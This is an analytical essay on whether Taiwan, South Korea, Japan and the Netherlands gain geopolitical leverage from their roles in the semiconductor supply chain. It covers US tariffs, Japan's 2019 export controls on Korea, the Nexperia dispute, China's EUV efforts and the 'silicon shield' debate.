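USTR's main example was a group of four chip factories planned for south-western Korea, to which Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argued that this kind of government support increases supply without increasing demand. This complaint is odd during a memory shortage, when American companies are among the buyers paying more. *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) quotes a Korean professor of semiconductor engineering who thought the aim was, as usual, to get more factories built in the United States.

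President Lee Jae Myung replied on 29 November that chip competition had become a contest among nations and that "the government now has a bigger role to play than individual firms do" (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). This did not help his own trade ministry, which was telling Washington that companies' investment decisions were behind the expansion. He had a better argument in the market, where chips were scarce and prices were soaring (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

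The Korean government said it did not plan major changes to its industrial policy. Even at the height of a memory shortage, it sought only to keep the 15 per cent tariff rate for which it had already made concessions. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said that keeping the rate would be "more than a good result".

### Does the chip exemption show leverage?

USTR's proposal leaves out memory chips, even though it cites them as a case of structural overproduction, according to 이 (2026), in *美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준*. 안 (2026) explained in the Korean newspaper *전자신문* that the proposal excludes goods already covered by Section 232, including chips, steel, cars and patented medicines. The omission therefore does not suggest a concession to Seoul.

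The data-centre exemption from the Section 232 duty let $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have come to nearly $36 billion. American importers would have had to pay it, and during a shortage they could not easily have made their suppliers absorb the cost.

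The exemption serves American interests, but it could still reflect leverage, because leverage always works through the other side's interests. Dependence on foreign chips did constrain a decision in Washington, but there is no sign that Taipei or Seoul could use that constraint. The exemption covers imports for US data centres from any country, neither government can withdraw it, and neither has obtained anything else by threatening to make it necessary. It may also be temporary, because a tariff would hurt American buyers less once new memory factories open in 2028 and supply improves.

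SK hynix's plans in New York came closer to a bargain. Its subsidiary Solidigm intended to spend about $45 billion on two factories there for NAND flash, the memory used for storage. SK hynix wanted to finance part of this by expanding its flash plant in Dalian, China. The expansion required US licences for more American equipment, which the Commerce Department was reluctant to grant because the equipment might increase the plant's capacity or improve its technology. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) presents the case as an example of Washington placing heavy burdens on the companies whose investment it needs.

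*Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States did not grant the licences and Solidigm cancelled the New York factories. An investment of the kind Lutnick had been demanding was not enough to change an export-control decision. The case is a limited test of South Korea's leverage, because flash is much easier to replace than HBM and a company, not the Korean government, requested the licences. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which should start mass production in the second half of 2029. Trump has kept up the pressure, warning after the TSMC ceremony that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent.

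Threatening HBM supplies would also be expensive for South Korea. The United States took only 15.8 per cent of South Korea's AI-related exports in the year to June 2026, but the Bank of Korea found that this understates the dependence, because much of the HBM that goes to Taiwan ends up in the United States inside finished processors. Im (2026), in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*, reports that the United States accounted for 69 per cent of SK hynix's revenue last year. A cut-off would stop American data centres from expanding, but it would also take away most of SK hynix's business. South Korea therefore struggles to meet Dylan's second condition, that the other side must lose more.

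### Have any of the four gained in AI itself?

Besides tariff relief, a chipmaking state might want processors for its own data centres, access to the best AI models, or a say in the rules.

There is little to report on processors. The two American fact sheets on Taiwan mention no guaranteed supply. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, but Nvidia decides who buys them, within US export law. In July, SK hynix and Microsoft signed a letter of intent on a large AI data centre, with President Lee present. The letter is only a first step, and although SK hynix's memory business may well have helped secure it, that would be a company using its market power.

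The main forum for rules on the supply chain is Pax Silica, which the US government launched in December 2025. Its declaration has 25 signatories, including the EU and Britain. Taiwan is listed as a "Non-Signatory Participant" because it endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement with the United States in January. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors but has a lesser formal status than many countries that make none. Signing has not brought much protection. The Dutch government, a signatory, still faces the MATCH Act, and USTR's November tariffs would apply to other signatories such as Japan, South Korea and the EU.

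Access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems, has been the clearest test of leverage. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. In early June it extended the programme to more than 15 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, according to Financial News (2026), citing the Financial Times. The extension also covered Samsung and SK hynix. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions also got access. But the list of countries also included Canada, France, India and Spain, so a place in the chip supply chain was evidently not a requirement. Taiwan was not among the countries named, although the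 list was incomplete.

The access lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company switched both models off for everyone. Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Glasswing also lost access, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026).

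Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not credit any allied government. The order had made no exception for the countries that supply the chips, and none of them is publicly known to have threatened to withhold supplies in response. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

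The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* reported that Korean experts concluded during the ban that South Korea should make more use of its place in the chip supply chain and develop its own foundation model.

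## What happens when supply is withheld, and does a chokepoint make its holder a target?

Japan is the only one of the four states that has clearly restricted chipmaking supplies to put pressure on another government. In 2019 it tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled against Japanese companies that had used Korean forced labour during the Second World War, and the victims moved to have the companies' Korean assets sold. On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a material for flexible displays). In August it also took South Korea off its "whitelist" of countries with simpler export procedures. Japan said strategic goods were leaking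 through South Korea to hostile countries. Koo argues in *Securitizing high-technology industries* that Tokyo really wanted to show its influence over Korean high-tech industry.

Koo puts Japan's share of the world market for the three products at 70 to 90 per cent. In Korean import statistics for 2018, Japan supplied 88 per cent of the photoresist but only 32 per cent of the hydrogen fluoride and 21 per cent of the fluorinated polyimide. Trade codes combine ordinary grades with the very pure ones that chipmakers need, and Japan was strongest in the pure grades.

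*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) provides the best measurement of what followed. It compares Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals elsewhere and of other goods to South Korea, before and after July 2019. Relative to that benchmark, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 87.9 per cent in value and 97.5 per cent in quantity. Exports of the other two chemicals did not fall. Japan had restricted only the photoresists for EUV, and in December 2019 it began allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. South Korea's chip exports did not visibly change.

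South Korea found some substitutes abroad. Imports of hydrogen fluoride rose by 281.5 per cent from the United States and 144.2 per cent from Taiwan. But in 2018 South Korea had bought only $0.6 million of it from the United States and $9 million from Taiwan, compared with $73 million from Japan. By a rough calculation, the increases would replace less than a quarter of the lost Japanese supply. Some of the American supply may have come from Japan originally, because Japan's own exports of the chemical to the United States nearly doubled. Samsung turned to Belgium for photoresist, but the supplier there was a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR.

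Korean producers probably did more to fill the gap. In January 2020 the government announced that a Korean company could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and by September Samsung was using Korean supplies in part of its production. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their plants and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. This suggests they already had much of the necessary knowledge and mainly lacked capacity.

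The dispute cost both countries money. The South Korean government budgeted 7.1 trillion won (about $5.4 billion) between 2020 and 2022 to support domestic materials, parts and equipment. Koo thinks it spent much of this badly, and notes that the number of companies in the sector whose profits did not cover their financing costs doubled between 2019 and 2021. Makioka and Zhang looked at four Japanese parent companies with South Korean subsidiaries. The parents' sales grew by 16.3 per cent in 2018, then fell by 0.7, 7.9 and 4.8 per cent in the next three years. The sample is small, and the pandemic makes it harder to tell how much of the fall the dispute caused. But sales at Japanese subsidiaries in South Korea grew by 21.2 per cent in 2020, so some production had probably moved there.

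South Korea also escalated outside the chip trade. It complained to the World Trade Organization and gave notice that it would leave an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, though it suspended that notice three months later. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese shops. The dispute ended in 2023, under new leaders in both countries. In March President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that a Korean fund, rather than the Japanese companies, would compensate the victims, and his government withdrew the trade complaint. Japan put South Korea back on the whitelist in June.

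Japan nominally got what it wanted on forced labour, but only after almost four years and a change of South Korean president. The previous government, which Japan had put under pressure, responded with subsidies and a lawsuit. Koo finds Japan's gain hard to measure, and takes Tokyo's quick response to Yoon's gesture as a sign that the restrictions were hurting Japan too.

### Could the Netherlands withhold machines from the United States?

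On 17 January 2026 President Trump, who wanted to buy Greenland, announced a tariff on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that had sent small numbers of soldiers there. The rate was to be 10 per cent from 1 February and 25 per cent from 1 June, according to Deloitte (2026). The same month, the Dutch think tank DenkWerk called for readiness to restrict ASML's exports to the United States.

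A ban on new machines alone would leave existing factories running, but cutting off parts and service would also affect them. In an EUV machine, tin from the light source gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the nozzle that produces the tin droplets wears out, so the factory has to clean or replace both. Engineers also have to keep recalibrating the machine so that each layer lines up with the last. Without this work, the machines would print fewer good wafers each month, though a stock of spare parts could delay the decline.

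Most of the EUV machines that print American AI processors are in Taiwan, so a Dutch ban on exports to the United States would also miss its most valuable target. It would hurt Intel and TSMC's new plants in Arizona, but TSMC's older plants in Taiwan would keep making Nvidia's processors. To stop that production, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, which had no part in the Greenland dispute and is home to ASML's largest customer.

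Washington could respond by withholding Cymer's light sources, without which ASML could not complete new EUV machines for anyone, or by using tariffs, cloud services or military support. According to IO+'s *Free market has become geopolitical, and Europe is falling behind*, the Dutch government's scientific advisers, the WRR, concluded that Europe depends on the United States and China for critical technology, energy and raw materials far more than they depend on Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* adds that the case for using ASML as leverage assumes that Europe can act together on export controls.

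EU governments responded to Trump's tariffs in January 2026 by discussing counter-tariffs and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the European Parliament froze its work on the EU's trade agreement with the United States. Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January after meeting Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who now heads NATO. The threat of European tariffs and a sharp fall in American share prices may both have influenced him. No government had restricted ASML's exports in response, so his retreat is not evidence that the company's machines gave Europe leverage.

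ASML might lose less by refusing only some customers. In the summer of 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that ASML should sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that develop AI peacefully, safely and under democratic control. They were thinking mainly of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, replied that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI. As long as ASML has more orders than it can fill, it could sell Terafab's machines to someone else and lose little revenue. But the US government could treat the refusal of one American company as it would treat a wider ban. In October Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that Terafab was expected to get its first EUV machine in mid-2027.

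### How China has retaliated

China's clearest use of a supply cut-off against the Netherlands involved much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic components for cars and other electronics. Wingtech was already on a US trade blacklist, and on 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The Dutch economics ministry took control of Nexperia the next day, according to Bits&Chips. It used the Goods Availability Act, Asia Times reported, and in early October a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

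On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's operations in China, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. A meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping on 30 October led the United States to suspend its subsidiary rule for a year and China to allow shipments for civilian use to resume. On 19 November the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order.

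The Dutch government therefore backed down on its own order about six weeks after China's export ban. But Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in force. *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* (Vimal, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and left all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator. The minister's order played no part in that decision, according to the court's own explanation, *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber* (Rechtspraak.nl).

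Wingtech forecast a net loss of 9 to 13.5 billion yuan ($1.3 to $1.96 billion) for 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*, and its shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 the court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia.

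China was retaliating for the takeover of a Chinese-owned company, not for the limits on ASML's exports. It has responded to chip controls mainly by restricting mineral exports. On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule on immersion machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. The requirement covered sales to every country, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan relaxed its controls. In December 2024 China banned exports of both metals to the United States the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

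China's rare-earth controls were more effective. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* treats rare earths and advanced chips as the two chokepoints that now stand out. China expanded its controls sharply in October 2025, soon after the US subsidiary rule, and suspended the expansion when Washington suspended the rule. This is the best recent evidence that a chokepoint can change American policy. But China can run its mines and refineries without American parts, and its economy is large enough to withstand a long trade war. None of the four chipmaking states has both advantages.

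The main Chinese measures against South Korea and Japan came from military and political disputes. Koo notes that China stopped sending tour groups to South Korea after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence system. South Korea kept the system but later assured Beijing that it would not add to it. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for using its armed forces. China responded in January 2026 by banning exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were for military users or purposes. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark. Armstrong (2025) found that Japan had made little progress in reducing its dependence on China for critical products, so it remains exposed to such measures. That exposure comes from Japan's imports, and Beijing could have exploited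 it even if Japan made no chip tools.

European researchers have considered using ASML to retaliate against China. If talks with Beijing failed, the Dutch could stop licensing any exports of immersion machines to China. ASML would immediately lose about a quarter of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban*.

### How close is China to its own EUV machine?

ASML's finance chief has argued that restrictions speed up Chinese competition. EUV is the longest-running test of that claim because China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype machine early that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

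In October 2026 a Chinese startup presented a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts, according to a headline in Bits&Chips. ASML's recent production machines use about 500 watts. The resist on a wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a source with 3 per cent of the power would take about 33 times as long to expose it, all else being equal. That is too slow for a factory to make chips economically. Even with a more powerful source, China would still need mirrors as good as Zeiss's and a machine that runs reliably for months.

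IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in June 2026 that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this.

Chinese chipmakers have got more out of the machines they already own. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred immersion and other DUV machines can print millions of high-end processor dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) for Huawei's AI chips this year. Both think tanks want tighter controls. AEI's figure is for what the machines can print, and low yields or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished processors well below it.

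Being denied EUV machines probably made China try harder to become self-sufficient, although that effort began before the Dutch licence lapsed in 2019. More than seven years later, China still has no EUV machine in production. South Korea, by contrast, replaced much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride in about a year, because its companies could expand plants they already knew how to build. If the Shenzhen project keeps to its schedule, ASML's monopoly will have lasted about a decade after the embargo began. That is a long time in a trade dispute, but not long enough for a country that wants a chokepoint to protect it permanently.

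### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

Taiwan hopes for more than trade concessions from its chips. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer military commitments, describes the silicon shield as the belief that Chinese and American dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an invasion and assures an American commitment to the island. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese industry needs chips from Taiwan.
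2. An invasion would stop their production.
3. The United States needs the chips too, and so has a strong reason to defend the island.
4. Beijing expects both the loss of the chips and a war with the United States, and decides not to attack.

Good evidence supports the second step. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that the company's factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan. China therefore could not expect to capture a working chip industry, but it might invade for other reasons.

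In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal in 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris doubted that the United States could still reliably deter China by threatening to defeat an invasion. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, preferably with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind.

Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, replied in 2022 that there was no need to blow up the factories, because they could not run without foreign equipment such as ASML's. If he is right, threatening to destroy them adds little to what Beijing already expects. The threat would also be hard to believe, because a Taiwanese government would have to destroy the chip industry when its people had most to lose. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts the industry at roughly 20 per cent of Taiwan's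 GDP.

A more basic objection is that China's aims are political. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and leaders who regard unification as a national duty may accept a severe economic loss to achieve it. US export controls have also reduced that loss by limiting China's access to the best processors TSMC makes. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that taking Taiwan could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. China could do this by stopping the factories, even if it couldn't run them, because the United States has more AI processors on order and would lose more than China. On this argument, American AI's dependence on Taiwan increases what China could gain by attacking.

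That China has not invaded is weak evidence either way, since it did not invade in the decades before TSMC existed.

The third step has critics too. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth because Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most, while the United States has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. That date is too early, because President Truman said in January 1950 that American forces would not defend the island, and he reversed this only in June, when the Korean War began. But the American interest is still much older than the chips, so moving chipmaking elsewhere would not necessarily end it.

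Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the shield could draw Americans into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most of them. Goldstein thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona could add to this risk by giving Americans an economic stake in the company, and could come to look like "a large bribe".

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) expects much the same effect and welcomes it, arguing that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by deepening American interest in Taiwan's security. It also says American factories are unlikely to replace Taiwan's in the foreseeable future, because demand will probably grow faster than their output. If so, the dependence will last for years. But an economic stake does not commit a president to fight, and in 2026 it did not even secure the arms sales Taiwan wanted.

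American dependence has already produced pressure to move the factories. Asia Times reported that before the January 2026 agreement, Lutnick had wanted half of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity moved to the United States, and Taiwan's vice premier refused. The National Interest's *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* argues that the shield encourages Taipei to rely on others, and recommends eroding Taiwan's dominance in chips while arming the island. Defense Priorities argues that belief in the shield has probably helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low. If so, the shield may have weakened Taiwan's armed forces, a deterrent that Taiwan does control.
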